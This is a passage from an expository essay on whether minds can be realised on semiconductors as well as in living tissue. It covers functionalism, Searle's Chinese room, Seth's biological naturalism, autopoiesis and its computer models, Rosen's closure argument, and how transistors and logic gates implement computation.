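# Can mental processes be reproduced on semiconductors as well as in living tissue?

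## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind use *substrate* to mean the physical material in which a process takes place, such as nerve cells in an animal or silicon in most computers. Animals perceive, remember and decide, and at least some of them feel pain. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed since the early decades of electronic computing about whether the same processes could take place on a semiconductor, or whether living tissue contributes something that silicon lacks.

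Living tissue and semiconductors acquire their functions in very different ways. A brain grows without anyone assembling it or assigning a task to each cell, and its cells make and repair their own parts for as long as they live, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Engineers make a chip by patterning silicon so that its electrical states step through a computation that someone has chosen. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) compares a computer to a car factory, because both turn inputs into outputs but neither makes itself.

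Whether this difference matters to the mind depends on which part of mental life we mean and what we would count as reproducing it.

### Cognitive capacities and experience

Remembering a route and deciding to turn left are higher-level processes, which many parts carry out together and no single neuron or transistor does alone. The term "mental process" covers two things that need separate names. A *cognitive capacity* is something a system can do, such as recognise a face, recall a fact or reason to a conclusion. *Experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is how things are for the system itself. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's terms, a creature has experience if there is something it is like to be that creature.

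A substrate might support cognitive capacities without experience. A satellite-navigation unit has the modest cognitive capacity to plan a route across a city, but few people think that planning feels like anything to the unit. Seth thinks such capacities and experience are logically independent, and plausibly independent under the actual laws of nature too. He thinks people conflate them out of self-regard, because they know they are conscious, think they are intelligent, and assume the two go together.

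In real animals, intelligence and experience are harder to separate. Regret, unlike plain disappointment, seems to require the ability to weigh competing plans and their consequences, so a creature without that ability could not feel regret. Some forms of intelligence may also depend on experience. If so, a system built on a substrate that cannot support experience will lack some abilities, and outsiders could observe those gaps.

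Understanding is harder to classify. *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), is mostly about intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about something. Searle remarked that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality, and he thought the same was true of a program that answered questions about stories. Others would count giving the right answers as understanding. It helps to use "cognitive capacity" for the performance, which everyone can observe, and to leave open whether the performance amounts to understanding.

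### Three senses of "reproduce"

To reproduce a mental process could mean describing it in a model, performing the same function, or having the same mental state.

Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. Seth explains that water is part of what makes something rain, and food is part of what makes something digestion, but a simulation contains neither. Programmers can simulate any mechanism at least roughly, so the existence of a simulated brain would show very little about whether semiconductors can reproduce mental processes.

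A calculator actually adds rather than just describing addition. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, observed that a simulated calculator also adds and multiplies, and that software imitating an old Atari console still lets people play the games. Simulating a computation means carrying it out. Seth accepts this and extends it to some of mental life. Because intelligence is broadly about doing, he allows that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent process may count as the real thing, as when computers play chess, or a version of it.

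In a further sense, reproducing a mental process means having the same mental state, so a machine that reproduced pain would feel it. Much of the dispute about substrate is over whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Simulating a thing does not in general produce it, as with a storm, but it does when the thing is a computation, as with addition on a calculator. Neither example is enough to settle which kind of thing pain is. Some defenders of machine experience reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth objects that this presupposes that computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but anyone who cites the dry weather computer as proof that computers cannot feel has likewise presupposed that feeling is like wetness.

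Engineers can also build something between a model and a mind, a device that shares more of the brain's physical workings than a program does. Almost everyone in this debate would expect an exact physical copy of a brain to have experience. It is an open question how similar to the brain a device must be to have it too.

### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalists think pain is more like addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the view that a state is a pain, a thought or a desire because of the role it plays in a cognitive system, not because of its internal constitution.

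Hilary Putnam (1967), in *The Nature of Mental States*, put the idea in terms of a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a set of states and a table. For every combination of current state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. Anyone who knows an organism's table and present state knows a good deal about how it will probably behave but nothing about its chemistry. Putnam proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, which requires something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The organism is in pain when those sensors send inputs to which its preferences assign a high negative value.

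Putnam's main argument was against the rival theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Its supporters would have to find one such state that occurs in every mammal, reptile and mollusc in pain (octopuses are molluscs, and Putnam had no doubt that they feel pain) and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. They would have to do the same for hunger, aggression and every other psychological state. A single psychological state shared by a mammal and an octopus, but with a different chemistry in each, would refute the theory. Putnam thought such a case overwhelmingly probable but admitted that he had not shown it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are almost identical in structure, so the brain state behind pain might also have evolved separately and turned out the same in both.

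*Multiple realisability* is the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. The octopus gives it only limited support, because it is alive and has neurons, and variation among nervous systems does not show that a mind could exist without one. Seth stresses that multiple realisability could be true even if some materials cannot support mental states.

Supporters of *computational functionalism* also claim that the organisation that matters is a computation, and that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the substrate. In its strongest form, the view requires a system to match the original's internal causal structure as well as its inputs and outputs. A digital computer with enough memory can run any algorithm, so if the relevant organisation is an algorithm, this view implies that a silicon computer could have a mind.

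### Biological naturalism

Searle attacked this last step with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. The man is carrying out a program without understanding Chinese, so Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

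Many readers reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the symbols mean. This will not persuade someone who thinks a memorised program could understand things that its host does not, but Searle objected that the only reason to believe in that second understander is a prior conviction that the program must be enough. He also denied that a program copying a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse would understand. Someone could run it on water pipes and valves, which would reproduce the formal pattern of the firing but lack the causal powers of the brain that he thought mattered. On his account, brains produce understanding much as mammary glands produce milk, and anything else that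 produces understanding must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle's view allows for minds without biological brains, though it is often misread as denying them. He thought that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could obviously think. He also allowed that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff, and called this "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. But he denied that a machine could have a mind solely because of its program. On this view, a silicon device could have a mind if silicon had the right causal powers. The weakness is that he never identified those powers, so nobody can inspect a chip for them.

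Later writers use *biological naturalism* for the broader position that mind, or at least experience, depends on properties of living systems that ordinary computers lack. Seth confines his version to experience, which he thinks belongs only to living systems, though perhaps not to all of them, and he does not insist that life be carbon-based. His proposal about what chips lack is also more specific than Searle's. Computer designers separate software from hardware, but nobody finds such a division in a brain, where firing, chemical signalling, growth and metabolism all affect one another and each neuron also keeps itself alive. If what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is, there may be no program to extract and run elsewhere. This seems the strongest argument for the view, since it needs no mysterious ingredient. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article,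 the philosopher Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive.

Biological naturalists also disagree about where a computer would fail. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes those who expect computers to fall short in what they can do from those who think a computer could match a frog or a person in every broad capacity and still feel nothing. The first group must name a capacity that experience requires and show that computers cannot realistically achieve it, but most of the leading scientific candidates look like things computers could do. The second group avoids that problem but must treat experience as making no difference to any important psychological ability. Schwitzgebel rules out neither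 position and thinks both still need supporting arguments.

### Weak and strong emergence

People often say that mind *emerges* from the brain, and some add that nothing could emerge from a chip because a programmer put everything there. "Emerges" has two meanings.

A property of a whole is *weakly emergent* when it follows from the parts but one can find it only by running or observing the system. The philosopher Mark Bedau defined this precisely in *Weak Emergence* (1997) for a system *S* whose parts change according to a rule *D*. A large-scale state *P* of *S* is weakly emergent if one can derive it from *D* and the external conditions (such as the starting arrangement), but only by simulation, applying *D* step by step.

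His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours were live at the previous step. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were live. One starting pattern of just five cells, the R pentomino, produces irregular debris, including small shapes that travel away across the grid, and is still growing after 150 steps. The rules and the starting pattern determine whether it will grow for ever, but Bedau knew of no way to find out except to run the game.

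*Strong emergence* is the more radical idea that truths about a property of the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not work out what it is like to see red. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", though he was criticising a version in which the whole has its own irreducible power over its parts. The philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, says that strong emergence, unlike weak emergence, is incompatible with the view that everything is physical.

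For cognitive capacities, the debate about substrate requires only weak emergence. Recall and recognition could follow from the activity of many neurons, or of many transistors, without any new law of nature. Experience may be strongly emergent, but even that would not favour cells over chips. Chalmers supposes that further laws of nature tie experience to physical states, so that duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate the experience. Such laws might link experience to the pattern of activity or to the living material, and the definition of strong emergence allows either.

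In a 1990 note, Chalmers himself wrote that the computations of a conventional program seem less emergent than the behaviour of a neural network, because the programmer's elaborate arrangement of the circuits supplies the complexity. But he saw that requiring simple parts in simple combinations would also exclude many biological systems, and he regarded emergence of this kind as partly a matter of what observers find surprising. The Game of Life blurs the contrast further, because a designer can impose a computation on patterns that themselves emerge. These patterns can serve as logic gates, devices whose two-valued output is a fixed function of their two-valued inputs, and the game's inventor, John Conway, proved that a suitable arrangement of them makes a universal computer.

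### Reliability and predictability

*Reliability* is how often a part gives the output its role requires, and *predictability* is how well an outside observer can say in advance what the part will do. The common contrast between erratic living things and dependable chips mixes these two properties.

A broken light switch that is always off is perfectly predictable. But if the people in the room want the light on half the time, the switch does what they need only half the time, which is no better than a coin flip. An observer guessing the next bit from a good random source, of the kind cryptographers use to make keys, will also be right half the time, however long they study the source. The source is still reliable, because its role is to produce ones and zeros in equal proportion with no pattern. If an observer could guess better than that, the source would be failing in its role.

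A part can also have one of the two properties while the whole it belongs to lacks the other. Every cell in the Game of Life follows its rule without error, but nobody can predict how the R pentomino will develop without running the steps.

Functionalism does not require predictable parts. Putnam included chance in his automata from the start and treated the deterministic machine as the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Being alive also does not determine how reliable or predictable a part is. If a computer used living hamsters as switches, better training might make them more reliable without making them any less alive.

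## How living matter produces itself, and how mind might grow out of it

Most scientific definitions of life are lists. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, divides them into lists of what living things contain, such as particular molecules, and lists of what they do, such as use energy, grow and reproduce. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued instead that a thing is alive because of the way its internal processes depend on one another. They coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for this organisation. Many who think that mind depends on life start from autopoiesis, because it is something definite that a cell does and a chip does not.

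### Autopoiesis

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. These components must take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

A bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes turn nutrients into new enzymes and into lipids, fatty molecules that line up to form a membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials from drifting apart, so they can keep reacting, and the reactions replace the lipids that the membrane loses. If either failed, the other would too. The cell constantly replaces its matter but remains the same cell for as long as this cycle continues.

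A system is *allopoietic* if it produces something other than itself. Chips are allopoietic, and so are ribosomes, the structures in a cell that assemble proteins. Ribosomes make some of their own proteins, but other processes put the ribosomes together.

The definition of autopoiesis does not require reproduction, since a mule is alive although it cannot breed, and a living unit must exist before there can be a second one. It also does not require a particular chemistry. Varela, Maturana and Uribe held that different kinds of components can have the same organisation if they stand in the right relations. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis on the theory, Von Kamp (2002) calls this a functionalist position, similar to Putnam's view of pain. An argument from autopoiesis that only carbon chemistry can support a mind therefore needs a further premise.

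### The 1974 computer model

To show the idea at work in something simpler than a cell, Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote a computer program. It keeps track of a grid on which each point is either empty or holds a particle of raw material (S), a catalyst (K) or a link (L). They called the raw material "substrate", in the chemist's sense of the word and not the philosopher's. Three reactions can occur:

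- *Production*: K + 2S → K + L. Where two neighbouring S particles lie next to a catalyst, the catalyst joins them into a link and remains unchanged. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
- *Bonding*: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. A link can bond to at most two others, and never at an angle sharper than 90 degrees. Links therefore form chains without branches, and a chain can close into a ring.
- *Decay*: L → 2S. At every step each link, bonded or free, has the same small chance of falling apart into raw material.

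The particles also move at random. Raw material can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot, and bonded links stay where they are. If a chain happens to close around a catalyst, raw material still gets in, and the catalyst turns it into links that cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, one of the trapped links may drift into the gap and bond there, so the ring holds in the material that keeps it closed.

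Because repair depends on chance, the ring can survive only slow decay. A closed ring with any space inside needs about ten links, and rings were viable only when the chance of decay was below about 0.01 per link per step. At 0.01, a ten-link ring loses at least one link in about one step in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Larger rings break more often because they have more links to lose.

In 1997 Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, set out to rebuild the program. He compared the published algorithm with the published results and found significant discrepancies (McMullin, 1997). In a companion report, he set the algorithm aside and described a new program that kept only the general chemistry (McMullin, 1997).

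McMullin and Varela (1997) found that this chemistry was incomplete, because self-maintenance required a further rule, which they called chain-based bond inhibition. It stops two links from bonding if either has a neighbour that is already in the middle of a chain. Without the rule, von Kamp explains, the spare links inside the ring tend to bond to one another, which fixes them in place and leaves none free to fill a gap. The 1974 paper does not mention the rule, and McMullin and Varela discovered it only by reading unpublished source code for an early version of the original program.

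With the extra rule, cells formed spontaneously and persisted, which confirmed the behaviour reported in the 1974 paper. But production, bonding and decay alone were not enough to explain it. Self-maintenance depended on a detail that someone had to put in, which is a reason for caution about how easily it arises from simple parts.

### Does the model produce itself or only depict self-production?

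Von Kamp argues that the simulated cell does not meet the theory's own definition, which requires the network to produce its components, because nothing in the program makes the catalyst. The last point of the 1974 paper's six-point checklist for recognising autopoiesis makes an exception for permanent components that help to produce others. Von Kamp suspects that the exception is there to allow for the catalyst. He also objects that a broken ring is no longer a boundary. A person looking at the grid sees a gap in a membrane, but the program treats the gap like any other open space, so on his view filling it creates a new cell rather than repairing the old one.

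The objection about the catalyst is stronger than the one about the membrane, because living cells survive small tears in their membranes, and few biologists would say that a torn cell stops existing and a different one replaces it. In any case, a programmer can fix both problems. In von Kamp's extended version, the catalysts make more catalysts, the ring grows without opening, and the cell eventually divides. He accepts that these cells are autopoietic.

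A program can therefore contain the right organisation, and other researchers have looked for it in the Game of Life, whose rules are even simpler. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* uses autopoietic terms to analyse a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Gaul (2025) describes a mathematical theory that was developed from such work and can predict how one of these patterns will behave and when it will die.

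Maturana and Varela held that an autopoietic system is alive only if it exists in physical space. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* likewise says that autopoiesis allows for artificial life made of chemicals but not for life in a program. *Computer Based Life* also concludes that programs cannot be living things, but it assumes this from the start by accepting chemical autopoiesis in physical space as the test for life.

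A better reason for the restriction than a definition is that no physical thing produces itself when the program runs, though the relations of production among its data may be as real as the sums in a calculator. In the program, a link decays because a routine draws a random number and deletes the link if the number is low enough. If a programmer removed that routine, the ring would last forever without repair. Molecules in a cell break down without anyone arranging it, and the cell has to obtain energy to replace them. The simulated cell also does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on.

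Physical self-production does not require much complexity, however. According to a 1974 proposal, chemists could make an autopoietic liposome, a tiny bubble with a lipid membrane, if reactions inside it produced the lipids. Von Kamp describes a related 1991 experiment in which chemists used microscopic droplets with a skin of octanoate, a soap-like molecule. At the surface of each droplet, octanol reacted with permanganate to make more octanoate, which joined the skin until the droplet became unstable and divided. At least one chemist has claimed that such droplets are alive. If so, something can be alive yet so simple that no one would be tempted to think it has a mind.

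### Rosen's claim that life is not computable

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that a computer could not even simulate the organisation of a living thing. If he was right, a simulated brain would lack the brain's chemistry and also fail to reproduce what the brain's cells do.

Rosen described organisms as *closed to efficient causation*. In Aristotle's terminology, an efficient cause is whatever makes a thing, so a closed system makes all its own makers. Hofmeyr, in *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell*, finds three kinds of maker in a cell, each dependent on the others. Enzymes carry out the reactions of metabolism. The cell's watery interior causes newly made protein chains to fold into working enzymes and other parts. Transporters in the membrane keep the interior at the right composition for folding.

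Rosen wrote the circle as a set of functions. Metabolism *f* turns raw materials *a* into products *b*:

*f*(*a*) = *b*

Enzymes wear out, so a repair process Φ uses the products to make *f* again:

Φ(*b*) = *f*

Something has to make Φ as well. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products can do this too:

*b*(*f*) = Φ

Substituting this expression for Φ into the repair equation gives *f* = [*b*(*f*)](*b*), so *f* appears in its own definition. Rosen concluded that no algorithm could model such a system, since an algorithm can only build on what has already been defined.

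Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation* (2009) by writing the closure in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can express exactly the computations a Turing machine can perform. In this notation, a function can take itself as an argument, and for every function *F* there is some *X* such that *F*(*X*) = *X*. An equation with *f* on both sides therefore has a solution that a programmer can write down. They concluded that closure creates no obstacle in principle to computer simulation, but left open whether it captures everything that matters about life.

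Their reply refutes Rosen's argument as he stated it. A solution to an equation is still far from a working metabolism, but researchers have also simulated a small chemical network that makes its own catalysts. The network settles into steady activity if it starts with enough catalyst, and otherwise it dies out. It can also recover after losing one of its catalysts completely.

The circle is less mysterious when we consider time, because a cell's enzymes today come from the enzymes it had yesterday, so no enzyme has to produce itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, add time to a model descended from Rosen's and say that it captures autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation. Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, found a deep conceptual link between Rosen's systems and autopoietic ones, so Rosen's claim against simulation would have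 counted against simulating autopoiesis as well.

A weaker claim still holds, that a computer could predict everything a metabolism does without having one. Seth puts metabolism in the same class as digestion in this respect. Mathematics cannot answer the separate question of whether mind needs a metabolism.

### From self-production to sense-making

The argument that mind grows out of life begins with the single cell. A cell makes the boundary that separates it from its surroundings, whereas a chip's manufacturer cuts its edges. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, argued that a cell that makes itself a distinct unit also gives its surroundings a significance they would otherwise lack. There is good evidence that cells make their own boundaries, but several more steps are needed to show that this gives their surroundings significance.

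One of them is *precariousness*. The parts of a cell break down, so the cell will stop existing unless it keeps working. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves this kind of instability. Defenders of the argument also assume that a precarious system has something at stake, so that events can be good or bad for it. But a candle flame also goes out unless it keeps drawing in wax and oxygen, and running out of wax is not bad for the flame. Defenders can reply that a flame, unlike a cell, does not make its own parts, but they still have to explain why making its own parts would make it bad for a system to stop existing.

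The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, saw another problem. Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, and a system that merely persists until it falls apart does not distinguish better conditions from worse ones. Di Paolo argued that it also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to detect when it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and to reverse course in time. The 1974 model cell lacks this ability. It repairs a break only if a spare link happens to reach it in time, and it behaves no differently when its supply of links is running low.

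Heylighen and Busseniers (2022), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, reach a similar conclusion from chemistry. They model an autopoietic system as a closed, self-maintaining network of reactions, and point out that in a changing environment it must also recover from disturbances. They make a good case that the system needs regulation, but this departs from the original theory, because regulation does not follow from self-production alone.

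A regulated system can engage in *sense-making*, which means treating things around it according to what they mean for its survival. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson uses the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. Sucrose has the same chemical structure whether or not any bacteria are present, but it is food only for an organism that can live on it.

The bacterium *E. coli* needs little machinery to find food. As Godfrey-Smith describes in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the cell compares the current level of a chemical with the level a few seconds earlier. If conditions are improving, it swims straight on, and if they are getting worse, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. These rules carry it towards sugar without a map of where the sugar is.

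Nobody disputes that bacteria swim toward sugar or that this helps them survive, but it is disputed whether the sugar means anything to the bacterium. A thermostat also responds differently to temperatures above and below its target. Thompson and others can answer that the householder chooses the thermostat's target, while the bacterium's comes from its own need to stay alive. This difference is real, and it explains why biologists can say that a bacterium is malfunctioning without mentioning anyone's purposes, but it does not establish that the bacterium has a point of view.

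### Metabolism and subjectivity

Godfrey-Smith gives the most careful account of how much metabolism contributes. He starts from the fact that metabolism happens in water at the scale of nanometres, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The parts of a cell cannot push against these collisions, because the forces on them are much stronger than the forces they exert. Instead, they work by biasing random motion so that on average it goes in a useful direction.

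Godfrey-Smith uses this picture against an argument of Leibniz's. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said that a visitor walking inside would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a visitor to a living cell would see something very different from a mill, so our intuitions about cogs and levers are a poor guide to what living matter can do. This weakens Leibniz's objection but doesn't show that the molecular storm itself produces experience. Most of us have no better intuitions about what electrons in silicon can do.

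His positive proposal is about what he calls *proto-cognition*, which includes sensing events and responding in ways that help keep the system alive. As far as he knows, all sequenced bacterial genomes contain at least some genes for adjusting metabolism to outside conditions, even that of *Mycoplasma*, which is among the simplest organisms known. He admits that metabolism and proto-cognition might still be separable, because cells could once have lived in surroundings so easy that they needed no such adjustments.

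Godfrey-Smith thinks a cell that maintains itself in this way has a minimal kind of subjectivity. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it does not control its own boundary or maintain a metabolism. He distinguishes this minimal subjectivity from experience. Bacteria and plants have it, but most people think neither has experiences.

A functionalist might go further and argue that if experience is how cognition feels from the inside, and bacteria have a little cognition, then perhaps they have a little experience. Godfrey-Smith does not dismiss this view, called *biopsychism*, but he prefers to say that experience requires richer sensing and action than a single cell manages. Bacteria are a problem for anyone who infers mind directly from self-production. They produce and regulate themselves, and they make sense of their surroundings as Thompson uses the phrase. So either bacteria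 have experience, or living in this way is not sufficient for it.

### What nervous systems add

Nervous systems are the obvious candidate for what is missing. Cells in plants and sponges affect one another's electrical properties, but neurons have long projections that let them influence distant cells without affecting everything in between. Godfrey-Smith describes this influence as fast, targeted and directional. He dates the first nervous systems to perhaps 700 million years ago and suggests that they may at first have served mainly to coordinate the animal's own body.

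That changed in the Cambrian period, which began around 540 million years ago. Animals with legs, claws and good eyes began to hunt and avoid one another, and nervous systems linked perception closely to action. He thinks it is reasonable to treat experience as a matter of degree from then on. He presents this as a suggestion, and it rests on the assumption that experience goes with complex behaviour.

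Research on human vision casts doubt on that assumption. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale distinguish two visual pathways in the brain. One recognises objects and gives rise to visual experience, while the other guides actions such as reaching, even in some people who say that they see nothing. If so much skilled behaviour happens without experience, experience may have appeared late in evolution and be rare among animals. Godfrey-Smith answers that later changes in the brain may have transformed older kinds of experience rather than created experience for the first time. He points to pain, thirst and breathlessness, which seem to break into our thoughts without needing an elaborate model of the world. These are good candidates for old forms of experience, but feeling basic to us does not show that they came first.

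Godfrey-Smith holds that an artificial system can really perceive, learn and remember, in the broad sense of those words, so he rejects Searle's view that it would only simulate doing so. But a cell has many small processes that maintain it while it handles signals, and an ordinary computer shares only the broad outline of what a brain does. He concludes that we have no reason to expect such a machine to have experience much like ours, though he does not claim that it would have none.

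His view is compatible with functionalism. He counts living activity among the functions that matter, and leaves open whether other chemical elements could perform them. On this account, an engineer who wanted to reproduce a mind would have to build something that maintains itself, which builders of AI systems and robots don't usually attempt.

### From bodily regulation to experience

Seth tries to use prediction to connect life to experience more directly. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. Seth holds that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. Experiments give this part of the account some support, since they show that expectations can change what people see.

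The brain also receives signals from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat and blood chemistry. It predicts these signals mainly to control them. A prediction that blood oxygen will be at a healthy level can act as a target, and the body changes its breathing or heart rate to make the prediction come true. Seth proposes that emotions and moods are how we experience these predictions, and that a basic, shapeless experience of being alive underlies them.

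Seth extends the story down to the cell using the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. To stay alive, an organism must remain within a small range of the states it could be in. A fish, for instance, must stay in water. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a sensory state *s* for a given kind of organism, the surprise of that state is −log *p*(*s*), and an organism that survives must keep its surprise low on average. Brains do this kind of regulation, and so does the metabolism of each cell, so Seth sees a continuous line from autopoiesis to the predictions that, on his account, make up experience.

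His account explains well why so much of what we feel concerns the body and why feelings matter to us. But it assumes that controlling a body by prediction feels like something. An engineer could build a robot that predicts its battery level and temperature and acts to keep both within safe limits. If prediction and control were enough for experience, the robot would have it without being alive. If they produce experience only when they serve a system that produces itself, then being alive must contribute something more, which the theory of prediction does not explain.

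Every uncontested example of a mind belongs to a living thing. This is the strongest evidence for a connection between life and mind, but it is weaker than it looks because all those minds belong to one family of organisms on one planet. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, describes the same difficulty in defining life, since nobody can tell from a single example which features are essential. Minds may need metabolism, or evolution may have produced them only in living things because, until recently, nothing else could perceive or act.

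## How computation is imposed on a semiconductor

A living cell must keep working to continue existing, but a silicon chip can sit unused for years and barely change. The chip does little until someone connects it to a power supply, and its behavior then depends on how its makers arranged the silicon.

### From doped silicon to a program

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly because each atom shares all four of its outer electrons with its neighbours, so few are free to move. Manufacturers change this by *doping* the silicon, which means adding a trace of another element. Phosphorus atoms have five outer electrons, so each contributes a spare one that can carry current, making the silicon n-type. Boron atoms have only three, so each leaves a gap, or hole. When a neighbouring electron fills the hole, it leaves another behind, so the hole moves as if it were a positive charge. Silicon doped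 with boron is called p-type.

A transistor combines the two types to make a switch. In one common design, two n-type regions lie a short distance apart in p-type silicon, and almost no current flows between them. An electrode sits above the gap, separated from the silicon by a thin layer of insulation. A positive voltage on this electrode draws electrons to the surface of the silicon below. Once the voltage passes a threshold of a few tenths of a volt, the electrons form a channel that lets current flow from one n-type region to the other. The voltage on the electrode can therefore turn the current on or off with no moving parts. Another design swaps the two types of silicon and conducts when the voltage on the electrode is low.

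Four transistors make a NAND gate, a logic gate with two inputs. Two ordinary transistors are connected in a row between the output and ground, and two mirror-image ones are connected side by side between the output and the power supply. If both inputs are high, the row conducts and pulls the output down to zero volts. If either input is low, the row stops conducting and the power supply pulls the output up. If we read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

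Every other logic gate is some combination of NAND gates. Five of them can add two binary digits *a* and *b*:

*n* = NAND(*a*, *b*)

sum = NAND(NAND(*a*, *n*), NAND(*b*, *n*))

carry = NAND(*n*, *n*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, then *n* is 0, the carry digit is 1 and the sum digit is 0, which together make 10, binary for two. Two NAND gates can also store a digit if the output of each feeds an input of the other. The pair then holds whichever of two states it was last set to.

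Signals take time to pass through gates, and some routes are longer than others, so a circuit's output may be briefly wrong after its inputs change. Designers deal with this by adding a clock, a regular pulse sent to all the storage circuits. These circuits take in new values only when the pulse arrives, and designers leave enough time between pulses for the slowest route to settle. The chip therefore moves from one definite state to the next, like the machines in Putnam's tables.

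A program is another set of stored voltages. At each step, the processor copies one instruction from memory, and the instruction's voltages open some routes through the circuit and close others. For example, one pattern sends two numbers to the adder, and another sends a result back to memory. Some instructions use an earlier result to determine which instruction comes next. The same chip can therefore run a chess program or an accounting program without any change to its wiring.

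### How restoration hides the physics

No wire stays at exactly 0 or 5 volts, because neighbouring wires, heat and the power supply all disturb its voltage. Engineers therefore assign a range of voltages to each digit. In transistor-transistor logic (TTL), a family of chips from the 1960s, manufacturers guarantee that a high output will be at least 2.4 volts and a low output at most 0.4 volts. The next gate accepts anything above 2.0 volts as high and anything below 0.8 volts as low. The signal can therefore drift by up to 0.4 volts in the wrong direction without causing a mistake. Engineers call this allowance the *noise margin*.

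The noise margin would soon run out if each gate passed on the disturbance it received. But a gate's output hardly changes when its input moves around within the high range or the low range, so most of the disturbance disappears. Suppose that each wire adds an error of up to *e* volts and that each gate passes on a fraction *g* of the error in its input. However long the chain of gates, the total error stays below

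*e* + *ge* + *g*²*e* + … = *e* / (1 − *g*).

With *e* = 0.1 volts and *g* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 volts, well inside the noise margin. If each gate passed on the whole error (*g* = 1), the total could reach 10 volts after a hundred gates. Engineers call the reduction of error at each gate *signal restoration*. It uses energy from the power supply and destroys information, since the output is the same whether the input was 2.5 volts or 3. An unusually large disturbance can still flip a digit, so important memory also uses error-correcting codes.

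Restoration lets software work independently of the physical details of the chip. No two transistors on a chip are exactly alike, and all of them behave differently when they warm up, but a program gives the same results as long as the voltages stay in their ranges. Programmers can write for a chip without knowing what kind of transistor it contains. Seth is correct that software and hardware can be separated in a computer but not in a brain. They can be separated in a computer because engineers worked hard to make that possible.

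### Designed, interpreted, or only in the eye of the beholder

People who say that a computation is imposed on silicon may mean that someone designed the device, that someone chose what its states stand for, or that the computation exists only relative to an observer. Only the third claim, if true, would undermine computational functionalism. Whether a creature is in pain does not depend on how anyone else describes it, so if computation did depend on an observer's description, pain could not consist in computation.

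Whether a device really performs a function has little to do with whether someone designed it. Engineers designed the artificial heart, and it moves real blood. If chance assembled an exact copy of a processor, the copy would add numbers just as the original does.

People also choose what the voltages stand for, and they have chosen differently at different times. As Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, points out, TTL represents "true" by 5 volts and "false" by 0 volts, whereas RS-232, a standard for connecting devices by cable, represents "true" by a negative voltage and "false" by a positive one. The choice can even change which logic gate a circuit is. If a low voltage means 1, the NAND gate becomes a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0:

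| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 (NAND) | If high means 0 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | high | 0, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | low | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |
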